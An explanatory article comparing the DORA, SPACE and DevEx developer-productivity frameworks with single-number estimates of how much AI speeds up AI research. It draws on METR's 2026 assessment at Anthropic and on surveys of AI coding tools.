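# Developer productivity frameworks and single-number speedup figures for AI research

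## What productivity measurement is and what AI speedup figures claim

Developer productivity is the rate at which people who build software turn working time into something of value. Companies have tried to measure it for decades to compare tools, identify struggling teams and decide where to spend money. Many researchers have given up on finding a single number and advise companies, through frameworks such as SPACE, to look at several measurements together.

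A newer question is how much AI speeds up AI research. AI companies use their own models to write code, launch experiments and read the results, so a better model may help them finish the next one sooner. These companies and AI forecasters often sum up this effect in one figure, for instance that research now goes twice as fast. Much of AI research is software work, so developer productivity frameworks and single speedup figures apply to largely the same activity, and it isn't obvious that both approaches can be sound.

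### Output over input

Productivity is valuable output divided by input. For skilled work the input is usually hours of labour, so a team that delivers in 30 hours what used to take it 40 has raised its productivity by a third. Output is harder to measure than input, but hours can also be a misleading measure, because developers work unrecorded evenings and AI tools add a second input, computing power, that hours don't include.

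Suppose a payments program stores every customer's balance in two places. The copies drift apart, and every few weeks somebody loses a day tracking down the difference. One developer spends a week finding the cause, then removes the second copy and the 1,500 lines of code that kept the copies in step. A colleague spends the same week adding 800 lines to that code to patch the latest discrepancy. By lines of code, the colleague produced 800 and the first developer produced minus 1,500, though they tie at one each by number of changes. The deletion is plainly the better week's work, because it prevents errors from reaching customers and saves days of work over the following year. Putting a number on that value would require knowing how many discrepancies the old design would have gone on to produce. That depends on the counterfactual, the history that would have followed without the change,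 which nobody can observe.

Nobody can count value directly, so people count or survey something that stands in for it, called a metric. Metrics differ a good deal in what they can detect.

Activity metrics count actions or outputs, such as lines of code, commits (saved sets of changes), pull requests (proposals to merge a change into the shared code) or runs of an AI agent. They are easy to collect because tools log them automatically, but they are ambiguous. A jump in commits may mean that a team has better tools, or that it is working late to get around a bad design.

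Outcome metrics measure what the work achieved, such as how often a service fails, how many customers keep using it, or how well a new AI model scores on tests. They reflect value more directly, but they arrive late and are hard to attribute to one person when dozens contributed.

Perceptual measures are people's reports about their own work, usually in a survey, such as whether they felt productive or how often they were interrupted. The payments developer's colleagues know that the program has stopped breaking, so a survey could capture a contribution that a count of lines would miss. But people misjudge their own speed. In May, METR (2026), a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, reviewed a risk report in which the AI company Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about model use. METR concluded that the survey was little evidence about the level of risk, citing its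 sample size, its question framing, and METR's own earlier research showing how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

The choice between these types can change the answer by a large factor. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports two results from a later METR investigation at the same company. In informal polls and interviews, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them, on average, around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Scores on a broad index of tests had been rising since October 2025 at an estimated 1.9 times their earlier rate. The results are compatible because the first is people's opinion of their own tasks and the second describes what the whole company's work produced. But either number could appear in a headline as "the AI speedup", and readers would get a very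 different picture depending on which one they saw.

### The DORA metrics

The best-known scheme for measuring software teams comes from DORA, short for DevOps Research and Assessment, a research programme that has studied technology organisations since 2014. (DevOps is the practice of joining up the writing of software with the running of it.) DORA concentrates on delivery, the stretch between the moment a developer finishes a change and the moment users have it. To deploy is to put a new version into live service. The current scheme has five metrics, which Harvey, in *DORA’s software delivery performance metrics*, defines as follows:

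- Change lead time: how long a change takes to get from version control, the shared record of the code, into live service.
- Deployment frequency: how many deployments a team makes in a given period, or how much time passes between them.
- Failed deployment recovery time: how long a team needs to recover when a deployment fails and calls for immediate action.
- Change fail rate: the share of deployments that call for immediate action afterwards, typically a return to the old version or an emergency fix.
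- Deployment rework rate: the share of deployments that nobody planned and that a team made because of an incident in live service.

DORA groups the first three of these as throughput, meaning how much change gets through, and the last two as instability, meaning how badly those changes go. The CD Foundation (2025), a Linux Foundation project, gives the example of a team that deployed 10 times, 3 of them unplanned, for a rework rate of 30%.

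After a decade of research on one fairly narrow part of developers' work, DORA was still revising what to count. *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics* (Harvey, 2026) reports that the first study, in 2014, tested whether four variables formed a "latent construct", meaning that they all reflected one underlying quantity, as marks in algebra and geometry both reflect skill at mathematics. Three of them did. Change fail rate did not correlate significantly with the others, so DORA left it out of its first definition of performance. By 2015 DORA had restored it, paired with recovery time as a measure of stability, and the researchers were reporting that the best organisations did well on both speed and stability. In 2023 they redefined recovery time because the old version combined failures caused by software changes with failures from outside causes, such as a data centre outage. They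 added the rework rate in 2024 because they suspected that change fail rate was a proxy for the amount of rework.

DORA's metrics also cover only a narrow stretch of the work. DORA starts timing when a developer commits a change, so it doesn't count the payments developer's week of thinking, and it records the deletion as a single deployment. If the repair worked, the benefit might appear months later as a lower change fail rate. Harvey advises teams to apply the metrics to one application at a time, and warns that blending them across teams or whole organisations can cause trouble because the circumstances differ so much. The metrics don't cover how developers feel about their work or how well they help each other. The SPACE framework, which one of DORA's founders published in 2021 with colleagues at GitHub, Microsoft and the University of Victoria, includes both.

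Any measure a company uses is subject to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. Harvey gives the example of an order that every application must be deployed several times a day by the end of the year. A team can comply by shipping trivial changes, which raises the count without benefiting users.

### What AI research and development consists of

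An AI company's research includes a lot of ordinary software engineering, but it also includes work that no delivery metric measures. *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D*, published by the research organisation Epoch AI in June 2026, lists the tasks involved. It is modelled on O*NET, a database of about 1,000 jobs in the American economy and their tasks, which economists use to estimate how automation affects work. O*NET itself is too coarse for this purpose. Its nearest entry to an AI researcher begins with a task about analysing problems to develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost anything an AI researcher does.

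Epoch AI sorted the work into six phases. For example, a team that wants its next model to handle long documents better must first *decide* that the project is worth the people and computing power that other ideas are competing for. It then has to *design* a new training method and an experiment to test it, and *build the* code and datasets. Next, it has to *run* the experiment by training one small model with the new method and one without, watching both for faults, and keeping the hardware going. Epoch AI also includes serving finished models to users in this phase. The team then has to *analyse* whether the difference between the two models is real and would hold at a larger scale. Finally, it has to *communicate* the result to colleagues, who decide whether to use the method in the company's next big training run, and the cycle starts again.

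Epoch AI lists over sixty tasks under the six phases and rates each on a scale of AI research automation, the use of AI systems to carry out parts of the research. At 0, AI adds nothing. At 3, it does large chunks of a task under close human direction, and at 5, it does the whole task with little or no human involvement. Epoch AI calls the ratings quite subjective. It also concedes that future AI systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like present human research, in which case a list of human tasks would miss what matters.

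The phases matter for any claim about speed because AI helps with some more than others. An agent that writes code in an hour instead of a week shortens the build phase but not the experiment's computing time. As AI takes over the tasks that are easiest to automate, the remaining tasks take up a larger share of researchers' effort and come to limit the speed of the whole cycle.

Output is also harder to define in AI research than in ordinary software. If the long-document method fails its test, the result is still useful because the company won't waste a large training run on it. Counting successful ideas would give that work a score of zero, much as counting lines of code gave the payments developer a negative score.

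### Several measurements or one figure

A speedup figure is any ratio that measures how much faster or more productive work is with AI than without it. The work may be a single task, a person's working day or a company's entire research effort. For a research effort, the ratio is usually called a progress multiplier, which is the rate of AI progress with AI's help divided by the rate the same organisation would have reached without it. Every speedup figure includes a counterfactual, whether or not it is stated.

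People who design productivity frameworks for software teams advise against relying on a single metric. Harvey lists "having one metric to rule them all" among the common mistakes, and tells teams to choose several metrics with some tension between them, so that careless efforts to improve one visibly worsen another. Deployment frequency and change fail rate are one such pair. In *Research acceleration* (2026), a current example from AI research, OpenAI reports agent use, experiments per researcher and task success rates separately, and cautions that overall progress probably won't increase as fast as these measures.

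Other organisations do publish a single number, and some attach consequences to it. On 5 November 2026 METR released *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the source of the 12 and the 1.9, after four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks inside the company. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's central conclusion was that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on easily measured tasks, with the true value anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders must take much of this on trust. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions, but Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him as adding that "it's hard to say exactly how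 much" AI is speeding up the work.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules on the safeguards required at each level of AI capability, contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and if the cause is plausibly AI's part in the work rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs. By that point Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development much more closely. In a filing to investors a few days before METR's report came out, the company said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation,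 thinks that it already has. She also uses the twofold figure to forecast that, if the acceleration compounds, what she calls the naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year.

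## The SPACE framework and its five dimensions

DORA's metrics cover delivery, and Nicole Forsgren, one of the programme's founders, wanted something that covered developers' work as a whole. According to her co-author Brian Houck in *Five years later*, a 2026 Engineering Enablement newsletter piece, she approached a handful of colleagues with a few dimensions already sketched out, and the group settled the rest on video calls during the pandemic. Forsgren, Storey and colleagues (2021) published the result in ACM Queue as *The SPACE of Developer Productivity*. Houck and the other three authors, Chandra Maddila, Thomas Zimmermann and Jenna Butler, worked at Microsoft.

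SPACE is an acronym for five dimensions: satisfaction and well-being, performance, activity, communication and collaboration, and efficiency and flow. Each dimension is a distinct aspect of productivity, approximated by one or more metrics. The article is addressed to people who run software teams and bases its argument on earlier studies, not a new experiment. Farrag (2026), in *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox*, a review of research on AI coding tools, calls SPACE the dominant framework for measuring developer productivity.

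### The five myths

Forsgren and colleagues begin with five common beliefs that they consider false.

The first myth is that productivity is all about activity. Besides being ambiguous, activity counts are incomplete because logs miss much of the work. Two programmers who solve a problem together at one keyboard may leave only one commit, and a brainstorming session leaves nothing in the logs.

The second belief is that productivity is only about individual performance. Forsgren and colleagues compare software development to a team sport. A developer who declines to review colleagues' code or avoids on-call shifts to protect her own output can look productive while slowing everyone else down.

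The third myth is that one metric can tell us everything, so a company can score its teams on "one metric that matters" and even compare itself with the rest of its industry. The article rejects this directly in only a few lines, on the grounds that productivity has several dimensions and depends heavily on context. Most of the support for this position comes from the article's discussion of the other four myths and the dimensions themselves.

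The fourth belief, which developers often hold, is that productivity measures are useful only for managers. Forsgren and colleagues think this comes from seeing managers misuse the measures, and point out that developers have found value in tracking their own work. The fifth belief is that productivity depends only on engineering systems and tools. Mentoring, keeping up morale and sharing knowledge also matter, and the article calls this work "invisible" because the usual metrics don't measure it.

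### The dimensions

*Satisfaction and well-being* covers two things. Satisfaction is how fulfilling people find their job, including the team, the tools and the company's culture. Well-being is how healthy and happy they are, and how the job affects both. Companies can survey employees on whether they would recommend their team, whether they have the tools and resources they need, and whether they are burning out. Forsgren and colleagues include the dimension because earlier research found that satisfaction and productivity are correlated, and because a fall in satisfaction might be an early sign of a fall in output.

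Their example is the switch to working from home in 2020, when commit counts rose while some developers struggled. *EngThrive* (Houck, Bozarth and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Microsoft measures its own engineers, reports that pull requests per developer rose by more than 20% in the first two months of compulsory remote work, while 78% of developers reported feeling burned out. A manager who saw only the pull request figure would have concluded that the change was going very well.

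*Performance* is the outcome of a system or process. It is the dimension closest to the value a company wants from its developers, but Forsgren and colleagues explain that it is hard to attribute to one person. A developer can write a lot of bad code. Good code may not help customers, and a feature that customers love may not help the business. Even when a business result can be traced to a developer, she may have had no say in which task she got. Forsgren and colleagues therefore recommend judging outcomes instead of output, using measures of quality (reliability, absence of bugs and continuing service health) and impact (customer satisfaction, adoption, feature use and cost reduction).

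*Activity* is the volume of work, measured by counting. The article lists design documents, commits, pull requests, code reviews, builds, tests, deployments and incidents (failures in live service that someone has to deal with). Forsgren and colleagues consider it almost impossible to count everything developers do, and they advise against basing decisions about a person or a team on activity counts alone.

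*Communication and collaboration* covers how people and teams communicate and work together. Suggested proxies include how easily people can find documentation or the right expert, how quickly a team integrates new work, the quality of its code reviews, maps of who is in contact with whom, and how long new members take to settle in. This work can interrupt the helper's own. For example, spending an hour explaining the payments system to a new colleague breaks the helper's concentration, but it may save the colleague a week.

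*Efficiency and flow* is the ability to complete work, or make progress on it, with minimal interruptions or delays. For one person, it concerns long stretches of undisturbed time, in which programmers describe getting "into the flow". For an organisation, it concerns how work moves from idea to customer, including how many times one team hands it to another and how much of the total time it spends waiting. DORA's lead time falls under this dimension. Forsgren and colleagues connect efficiency and flow to all the other dimensions and warn that improving it can make others worse. Pushing for speed may let more bugs through, and a developer who blocks every interruption may leave colleagues stuck.

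Each dimension has three levels: the individual, the team or group, and the system, meaning the end-to-end path that work takes through an organisation. The article gives example metrics for every combination of dimension and level, and the table below lists some of them. An asterisk marks the metrics that Forsgren and colleagues say need extra caution because they can reflect too many other things.

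| Dimension | Individual | Team or group | System |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction and well-being | Satisfaction with assigned code reviews; retention* | Developer satisfaction; retention* | Satisfaction with the engineering system |
| Performance | Code review velocity | Code review velocity; story points shipped* | Customer satisfaction; reliability |
| Activity | Commits; coding time; lines of code* | Story points completed* | Frequency of deployments |
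| Communication and collaboration | Quality of reviews given; quality of meetings* | Pull request merge times | Knowledge sharing and ease of finding documentation |
| Efficiency and flow | Perceived productivity; lack of interruptions | Handoffs | Speed of work through the whole system |

Story points are units of estimated effort that some teams attach to their tasks. Retention has an asterisk because people stay or leave for many reasons, including pay and a partner's new job, and because some managers block transfers to protect their own figures. Metrics also don't always fit neatly into one dimension. The article's chart lists deployment frequency under activity, while the text discusses it as a measure of flow.

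### One code review, five dimensions

Forsgren and colleagues illustrate the dimensions with a single practice, code review, in which one developer checks another's change before it joins the shared code. Suppose, for example, that the payments developer has finished deleting her 1,500 lines and sends the change to a colleague.

The number of code reviews completed is an activity metric, and it rises by one whether the reviewer reads every line or approves the change after a glance.

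In the SPACE framework, review velocity, or how fast reviews come back, is a performance metric. A reviewer who replies within the hour deserves part of the credit for a high velocity. But some teams leave every review open for 24 hours so that everybody can comment, and there a reviewer's velocity mostly reflects the policy. Forsgren and colleagues therefore treat it as a metric of both the individual and the team.

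The quality or thoughtfulness of a reviewer's comments is a measure of collaboration. For example, a reviewer might notice that a monthly report still reads from a copy of the data that the code change removes. Neither the number of reviews nor their speed would reflect that.

Efficiency depends on when a reviewer responds to a request. Dropping other work immediately breaks the reviewer's concentration, but waiting until Friday leaves the colleague who requested the review unable to continue. Doing reviews in two batches a day might suit them both tolerably well. A company could study this by logging how long reviews take and asking developers how disruptive they are.

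A satisfaction survey could show whether he sees reviewing as a chance to learn and influence the code, or as a chore that always falls to him. If he does three times as many reviews as anyone else on the team, that workload may make him want to leave, even though it gives him an excellent activity figure.

### Rules for choosing metrics

SPACE gives advice on choosing metrics rather than prescribing a fixed set, and each piece of advice is meant to prevent a particular mistake.

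Teams should measure at least three dimensions. A company that already counts commits might think it is being thorough if it adds pull requests and coding time, but all three measure activity and will tend to miss the same things. Forsgren and colleagues suggest adding the time that pull requests take to merge and a survey question about perceived productivity.

At least one metric should be perceptual, such as a survey response. Logs can't show that a team is meeting its targets through exhausting workarounds, or that a new way of working is going so well that other teams should copy it. Forsgren and colleagues also claim that people's reports are often more accurate and complete than what a company can observe from its systems. How accurate the reports are depends a good deal on the question. Developers know whether meetings broke up their day, but they find it much harder to judge how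 many times faster AI makes them, as METR's doubts about Anthropic's survey showed. The article's suggested question about perceived productivity is somewhere in between in difficulty. The rule is safest when the survey is used with metrics that could contradict it.

Metrics should also be in tension, as Harvey advises for DORA's. If a company rates a team only on story points, its members have good reason to collect points and leave the training of new colleagues to somebody else. Forsgren and colleagues compare a team that defines productivity as lines of code with one that also counts code review quality and customer satisfaction. The second team still uses the bad metric, but the other two counterbalance it. Forsgren and colleagues also see metrics as signals to employees about what the company values, so adding or removing one changes behaviour even when no reward is attached.

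There should be only a handful of metrics. Following the first three rules could lead to a page of forty charts, which Forsgren and colleagues expect would confuse people and reduce their motivation, since a long list of targets feels unattainable. The metrics don't have to cover every dimension.

Finally, companies should report only anonymised results for teams or groups. A third of the article's chart consists of individual-level metrics, but a company can collect data from individuals without scoring them, and developers can choose to analyse their own data, for instance to learn which hours suit them best. Scoring individuals invades their privacy and rewards the selfish behaviour that the second myth describes. Forsgren and colleagues also note that reporting on individual productivity is illegal in some countries. Houck, Bozarth and colleagues go further in *EngThrive*, arguing that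 productivity, unlike job performance, can't be measured for individuals at all, because so much of it depends on the system they work in.

Even a well-chosen set of metrics can mislead if a company ignores differences among the developers it measures. Forsgren and colleagues cite research in which women were more likely than men to receive negative comments in code review, so a review-quality score could reflect that bias. People in some cultures give higher survey ratings than people in others, which makes comparisons between offices unreliable. Yearly totals of almost any metric put parents who took leave at a disadvantage.

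### What studies of AI coding tools have measured

Most of the studies in one review of AI coding tools fall short of the SPACE article's minimum of three dimensions. *The Impact of LLM-Assistants on Software Developer Productivity* (Mohamed, Assi and Guizani, 2026) covers 39 peer-reviewed studies published between 2014 and 2024, selected from 9,756 records in six digital libraries, and classifies each by the SPACE dimensions it measured. Only 17 studies measured three or more dimensions, and six of those measured at least four. Of the other 22, 18 measured two dimensions and four measured one.

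The rule was meant for companies judging how their teams are doing, so it would be unfair to call all 22 studies bad. A researcher who wants to know whether a tool shortens one kind of task can reasonably measure only that, but the result is misleading if readers take it as a finding about productivity in general. One study in the review covered 70 large companies and found a correlation of −0.45 between reported gains in productivity and in code quality. Companies that reported larger gains in one tended to report smaller gains in the other, so a study that measured only speed would have given a more favorable picture.

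Of the 39 studies in the review, 30 covered satisfaction, 25 performance, 23 efficiency, 12 activity and 10 communication. Satisfaction came up most often because studies asked how developers like the tools, but none examined well-being, the other half of that dimension. Seven of the ten communication studies dealt with how a developer works with the AI, and only three looked at how people work with each other when AI is around.

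In *Beyond the Commit*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether two popular measures of an AI tool agree. They surveyed 2,989 engineers at the bank BNY Mellon about how satisfied they were with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, and how much time it saved them each week. About 86% were satisfied or very satisfied, but around 60% reported saving less than an hour. Across the 2,754 people who answered both questions, the correlation was 0.34, so answers to one question account for only about 12% of the variation in answers to the other. Nearly 400 developers were very satisfied but reported saving no more than half an hour a week, and over 100 reported saving more than two hours but were neutral or unhappy.

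Some of that gap is probably noise. People are bad at estimating time saved, and both questions offered only five possible answers, so the measured correlation would have been below 1 even if satisfaction and real time savings were perfectly correlated. But noise alone can't easily explain a group of 400 people. A company that used satisfaction as a proxy for speed would have been badly misled.

Chen and colleagues also interviewed 11 of the bank's developers about what productivity with AI means to them, and identified six factors. They consider three to be covered by SPACE or DORA: frustration and mental load, the rate of finishing tasks, and how easy the resulting code is to review. The three they consider missing from both frameworks are self-sufficiency (how far developers can manage without asking colleagues or searching the web), long-term technical expertise, and a sense of ownership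 of the code. On ownership, one interviewee said that someone who has written most of a program knows where to look when it breaks. Eleven interviews at one bank can show that a concern exists but not how common it is, and the developers were talking about Copilot rather than agents that carry out whole tasks.

### Collaboration in two surveys

The best-known application of SPACE to AI is *The SPACE of AI*, a Microsoft study by Houck, Lowdermilk and colleagues that combined a survey with interviews and observation. According to Engineering Enablement's summary of the same name, the survey drew 530 responses, mostly from Microsoft, with others from companies including Airbnb, Meta and Netflix. Among regular users of AI, 90% said it made them more productive. By dimension, 88% saw an improvement in how much they got done and 82% in efficiency (both figures appear in *EngThrive*), compared with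 71% for delivering value to customers and 62% for job satisfaction. Only 48% thought AI had improved their ability to collaborate with teammates.

Houck has since described collaboration as the one dimension that most developers don't think AI has improved. That is only narrowly correct, since *EngThrive* gives the same result as 49%, and with about 500 responses, chance alone could move a percentage by about four points in either direction. The 14-point gap between collaboration and the next-lowest dimension is much more convincing than which side of 50% the figure falls on. Very few developers saw a decline in collaboration and many were neutral, according to ITPro's *Microsoft claims AI is augmenting developers rather than replacing them*. In the interviews, managers mentioned fewer interruptions because developers took quick coding questions to the AI, and an executive thought people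 were relieved not to have to ask colleagues basic questions.

There are reasons to be cautious about the higher percentages. They measure how many people agreed that AI helped, not how much it helped. Most respondents worked for a company that sells AI coding tools. The answers are also older than the paper. Microsoft's research site lists *The SPACE of AI* (2025) as unpublished work from August 2025, but Houck (2024) had already presented percentages from the survey in *Launching DevEx into SPACE* the year before, when AI tools mostly suggested code instead of writing whole changes by themselves.

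A second survey based on SPACE, *The Fast and Spurious* (Afroz, Feng and colleagues, 2025), found much less change. The researchers recruited through 56 open-source communities and kept 415 of 688 responses after removing invalid ones. They compared people who often or always used AI with people who used it sometimes, rarely or never. Frequent users had slightly higher median scores in four dimensions and the same median in communication and collaboration, but every median fell within the range that the researchers classed as no change. A larger share of frequent users found their workload manageable (68.6%, against 55.3% of the others), but over 60% of both groups reported exhaustion.

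Houck asked respondents whether AI had helped, while Afroz and colleagues asked about particular quantities, so the two surveys may not really disagree. No validated SPACE questionnaire existed when Afroz and colleagues designed their survey, so they adapted older ones. One of their three performance items is lines of code changed per day, even though the SPACE article lists that as an activity metric and warns about its use. Their collaboration items cover the number of meetings and emails and the time spent on them. A developer who stopped asking a senior colleague for advice might report no change on any of these, so the flat result for collaboration is weak evidence that collaboration didn't change.

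Smaller studies suggest that developers who use AI interact less with their colleagues. Mohamed and colleagues describe field research in which developers asked a chatbot before a colleague, partly to avoid revealing what they didn't know, and teams missed the conversations they used to have. Participants in *A Preliminary Study on the Impact of AI in the Creativity* (2026) reported less interaction with their peers and weaker mentoring. The executive in Microsoft's study may well be describing the same change as these teams. Fewer questions mean fewer interruptions in the short term, but they may also mean that junior developers learn less from senior ones over a few years. It would be hard to separate these two effects with a survey that asks whether AI has improved collaboration.

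### The authors' view five years later

In 2026 all six SPACE authors met in person for the first time, on a panel at the University of California, Irvine. Houck had no recording to share, so his written account is the only detailed record to hand. It appeared in Engineering Enablement, the newsletter of DX, a company that sells developer surveys and metrics, including the survey platform that BNY Mellon used. By July, Aviator's *How AI Broke Developer Productivity Measurement with Brian Houck (DX)* (2026) described Houck as an applied scientist at DX. Houck isn't a neutral judge of how the framework has aged, because he co-wrote it and his account was published by a firm that benefits when companies measure more things. Still, the panel's views on particular metrics are specific enough to assess.

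Activity provoked the most discussion. Counts of code and pull requests are popular again as companies announce what share of their code AI has written, and Butler complained that people were forgetting what researchers had already learned about relying on such counts alone. The counts are still easy to collect, but Maddila pointed out that one developer directing a swarm of AI agents can produce an enormous number of pull requests. Pull request counts used to be at least loosely related to human effort, because a person had to write each one. Agents weaken that relationship further, and the count doesn't include the work reviewers do to check the agents' output.

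According to Houck, nobody on the panel wanted to abandon activity metrics. His example of a good one is the time a new employee takes to get a first change into the shared code. Managers can cheat by assigning a trivial first task, such as correcting a typo, but the new employee still has to set up the tools, find her way around the code and go through a review. Houck reports that even trivial first changes led to good long-term results at Microsoft. He argues that companies should pick metrics for which cheating still produces the behaviour they wanted. Most counts of AI output would fail this useful test, because an agent can raise them with unnecessary pull requests that teach nobody anything.

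The panel also discussed politics, with managers across the industry asking how many developers they still need. Zimmermann thought five dimensions were harder to exploit than one because they often give conflicting results. Butler said her group uses a more direct safeguard, giving executives broad trends and refusing to let individual managers look up their own people, because it believes frightened employees don't do good work.

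When asked what they would add to SPACE now, its creators kept the five dimensions and named concerns to include within them. The most consistent answer was trust, which Houck says had been in the framework all along under another label. Five of the studies in Mohamed and colleagues' review had already measured developers' trust in AI tools, and the reviewers filed it under satisfaction. The panel was also concerned about loss of understanding, which Houck calls cognitive and intent debt. As AI writes more of a program, fewer people may know how it works or why it was built that way. Another addition was deskilling, the worry that developers who rely on AI will lose their skills. Houck also lists addiction-like use of AI tools as a well-being concern.

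Loss of understanding and deskilling closely match the ownership and expertise that Chen and colleagues heard about at BNY Mellon. Two groups identified them separately, which is some reason to take them seriously, but the evidence so far is mainly developers' and researchers' worries. Testing whether skills decline would require following the same developers for years, and the tools would have changed by then.

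Maddila proposed to leave the structure alone and "rebalance the rubric", with somewhat less attention to activity and more to well-being. The article explains which kinds of metrics to collect and why, but it doesn't assign weights to the dimensions or give a method for rebalancing them. Two companies with identical results could therefore rebalance in opposite directions and disagree about whether their developers had become more productive.

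## The DevEx framework and the return of a combined score

SPACE can help a company notice that its developers have become less productive, but it doesn't identify what to fix. In 2023, Nicole Forsgren and Margaret-Anne Storey, who had co-written SPACE, published a paper on the causes with Abi Noda, the founder of DX, and Michaela Greiler, who also worked there. *DevEx* (Noda, Storey and colleagues, 2023) defines developer experience, or DevEx, as how developers feel about, think about and value their work. They argue that companies raise productivity mainly by removing everyday friction, such as unclear tasks, constant interruptions and painful releases. Earlier research by three of the four had found 25 factors of this kind, and the paper groups them into three dimensions.

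### Three dimensions, each measured twice

*Feedback loops* concern the speed and quality of the responses developers get to their actions. After changing a program, a developer waits for the computer to rebuild it, then for automated tests to run, then for a colleague's approval. If a response is slow, she either sits idle or starts another task that she has to drop when the response arrives.

*Cognitive load* is the amount of mental processing a task requires. Some of it comes from the difficulty of the problem, which a company can't do much about. But companies can reduce the load added by disorganised code, missing documentation and release procedures that developers have to work out for themselves each time.

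*Flow state* is full absorption in the work, with energy and enjoyment. Interruptions and delays break it. Noda and colleagues add that it depends on clear goals, stimulating tasks and some control over one's working day.

The paper recommends measuring each dimension through both a survey of developers' perceptions and workflow data, which records how systems and processes behave. Either can be misleading on its own. Code reviews may come back quickly but still annoy the people who keep interrupting their own work to write them, and developers may be content with a slow build process. The table below shows one pair of the paper's measures for each dimension, with invented figures for the payments team.

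| Dimension | Survey result (average out of 5) | Workflow data | What the pair suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback loops | Satisfaction with the time it takes to deploy a change: 4.1 | Deployment lead time: 6 days | Developers have got used to a slow release process |
| Cognitive load | Ease of understanding documentation: 2.0 | Documentation improvements: 45 in three months | The team updates its documentation often but doesn't explain what readers need |
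| Flow state | Ability to focus and avoid interruptions: 2.2 | Blocks of time without meetings: 8 a week | The interruptions come from something the calendar doesn't record, such as chat messages |

Noda and colleagues also want companies to track a few overall measures: how easy developers find it to deliver software, how engaged or satisfied they are, and how productive they feel. Otherwise a company might cut meetings to protect people's concentration and not notice that working together had become harder. All three measures are based on developers' perceptions, so the workflow data help to explain a problem but don't determine whether things have improved. Noda and colleagues warn against company-wide averages, which can hide the troubles of a small group such as mobile developers. Like productivity, they write, developer experience "cannot be boiled down to a single metric or dimension".

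### How SPACE and DevEx would record slow tests

According to a white paper from DX, engineering leaders constantly ask whether to use DORA, SPACE or DevEx. SPACE describes the dimensions of productivity, while DevEx describes working conditions that it treats as causes of productivity, so it is a mistake to see these two as rival lists of productivity metrics. They are easy to confuse because SPACE has a dimension called efficiency and flow and DevEx has one called flow state.

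Suppose the payments team's automated tests take 50 minutes to run. In DevEx this is a problem with feedback loops. The test system's logs would show the 50 minutes, and the survey would probably show that developers are unhappy with test speed. Flow might suffer too, since people start other work while they wait.

In SPACE, the same problem would appear mostly through its consequences. The team might merge fewer changes (activity), take longer to get work to customers (efficiency and flow) and be less satisfied with its tools (satisfaction). If developers started skipping the tests, reliability might fall (performance). A manager with these figures would know that something was wrong, but could just as easily blame understaffing or a difficult project.

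DevEx has the opposite weakness. The company can't tell from a score of 1.8 for test speed whether it has lost anything of value, because the developers may be using the 50 minutes to review one another's code. If the team cut the test run to 8 minutes, the DevEx measures would improve almost at once. The SPACE metrics should improve some weeks later if slow tests were holding the team back. If they didn't, the company would have learned that the bottleneck was elsewhere, which it couldn't have found out from either framework alone.

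The two frameworks overlap somewhat. SPACE counts waiting time under efficiency, so a team could file the 50 minutes there, and DevEx includes perceived productivity among its overall measures. But the difference between a condition and a result matters for judging everything DX built afterwards.

### The evidence in *DevEx in Action*

The 2023 paper supported its causal claim with earlier research and two company stories. In one, eBay's developers released software twice as often after a year of improvements, but without a comparison group nobody can tell how much of the increase came from DevEx. *DevEx in Action* (Forsgren, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2024) tried to measure the connection statistically.

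Over five weeks, DX invited 2,213 developers at its customer companies to take a short extra survey right after its regular one. Of these, 219 (9.9%) completed it. About 78% of respondents worked in technology companies and 91% in companies with more than 500 employees. Three of the study's six authors were affiliated with DX.

Nine questions covered conditions, such as how much time developers had for deep work, how often an answer to a technical question took more than ten minutes, and how easily they could understand the code. Another nine covered outcomes at three levels. For the individual, the survey covered learning, creativity and feeling productive. For the team, it covered code quality and technical debt, the shortcuts in old code that slow down new work. For the organisation, it covered how often developers looked for other jobs, and whether their company supported innovation,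 met its goals and was profitable.

Flow state and low cognitive load were associated with better outcomes at all three levels, while feedback loops were linked only to team outcomes. The seven statistically significant links had coefficients between 0.14 and 0.42. A coefficient of 0.3 for flow, for example, means that a developer whose flow is one standard deviation above average tends to report outcomes 0.3 standard deviations above average, if the other two conditions are equal. That would put her at roughly the 62nd percentile for outcomes, compared with the 84th for flow. The associations were moderate, and together the three conditions accounted for between 20% and 32% of the variation in outcomes at each level.

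The article also reports that developers with plenty of time for deep work felt 50% more productive than those without it, and that those who understood their code well felt 42% more productive than those who didn't. Respondents rated, on a five-point scale, how far they agreed that they had "felt very productive over the past month". The article doesn't explain how it turned those answers into percentages. The 50% can't be read as a speedup of 1.5, because the answers measure agreement rather than the amount of work done.

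### What one survey can and cannot show

A survey in which the same people report both the conditions and the outcomes can show that the two are correlated in their answers. If developers with bad tools had reported being just as productive as everyone else, that would have counted against the DevEx theory.

The study can't establish that the conditions produced the outcomes. A developer who has had a miserable month because of a new manager might rate his tools as clumsy, his code as confusing, his own productivity as low and his company as hostile to new ideas. His answers would be correlated even though his tools hadn't changed. The outcomes could also affect the conditions, since someone who gets a lot done in a program comes to understand it well. Seniority might affect both, because senior developers often get the interesting tasks and control their own calendars, and they may feel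 more productive for unrelated reasons. For privacy, the study collected no data on experience, so it couldn't adjust for seniority. It adjusted only for company size and industry, neither of which made a significant difference.

Respondents may also lack the knowledge to report some outcomes accurately. The study measured profitability by asking developers whether they agreed that their organisation is profitable. A link between flow and that answer might mean that good working conditions raise profits, that profitable companies can afford good conditions, or that contented employees think well of their employer's finances.

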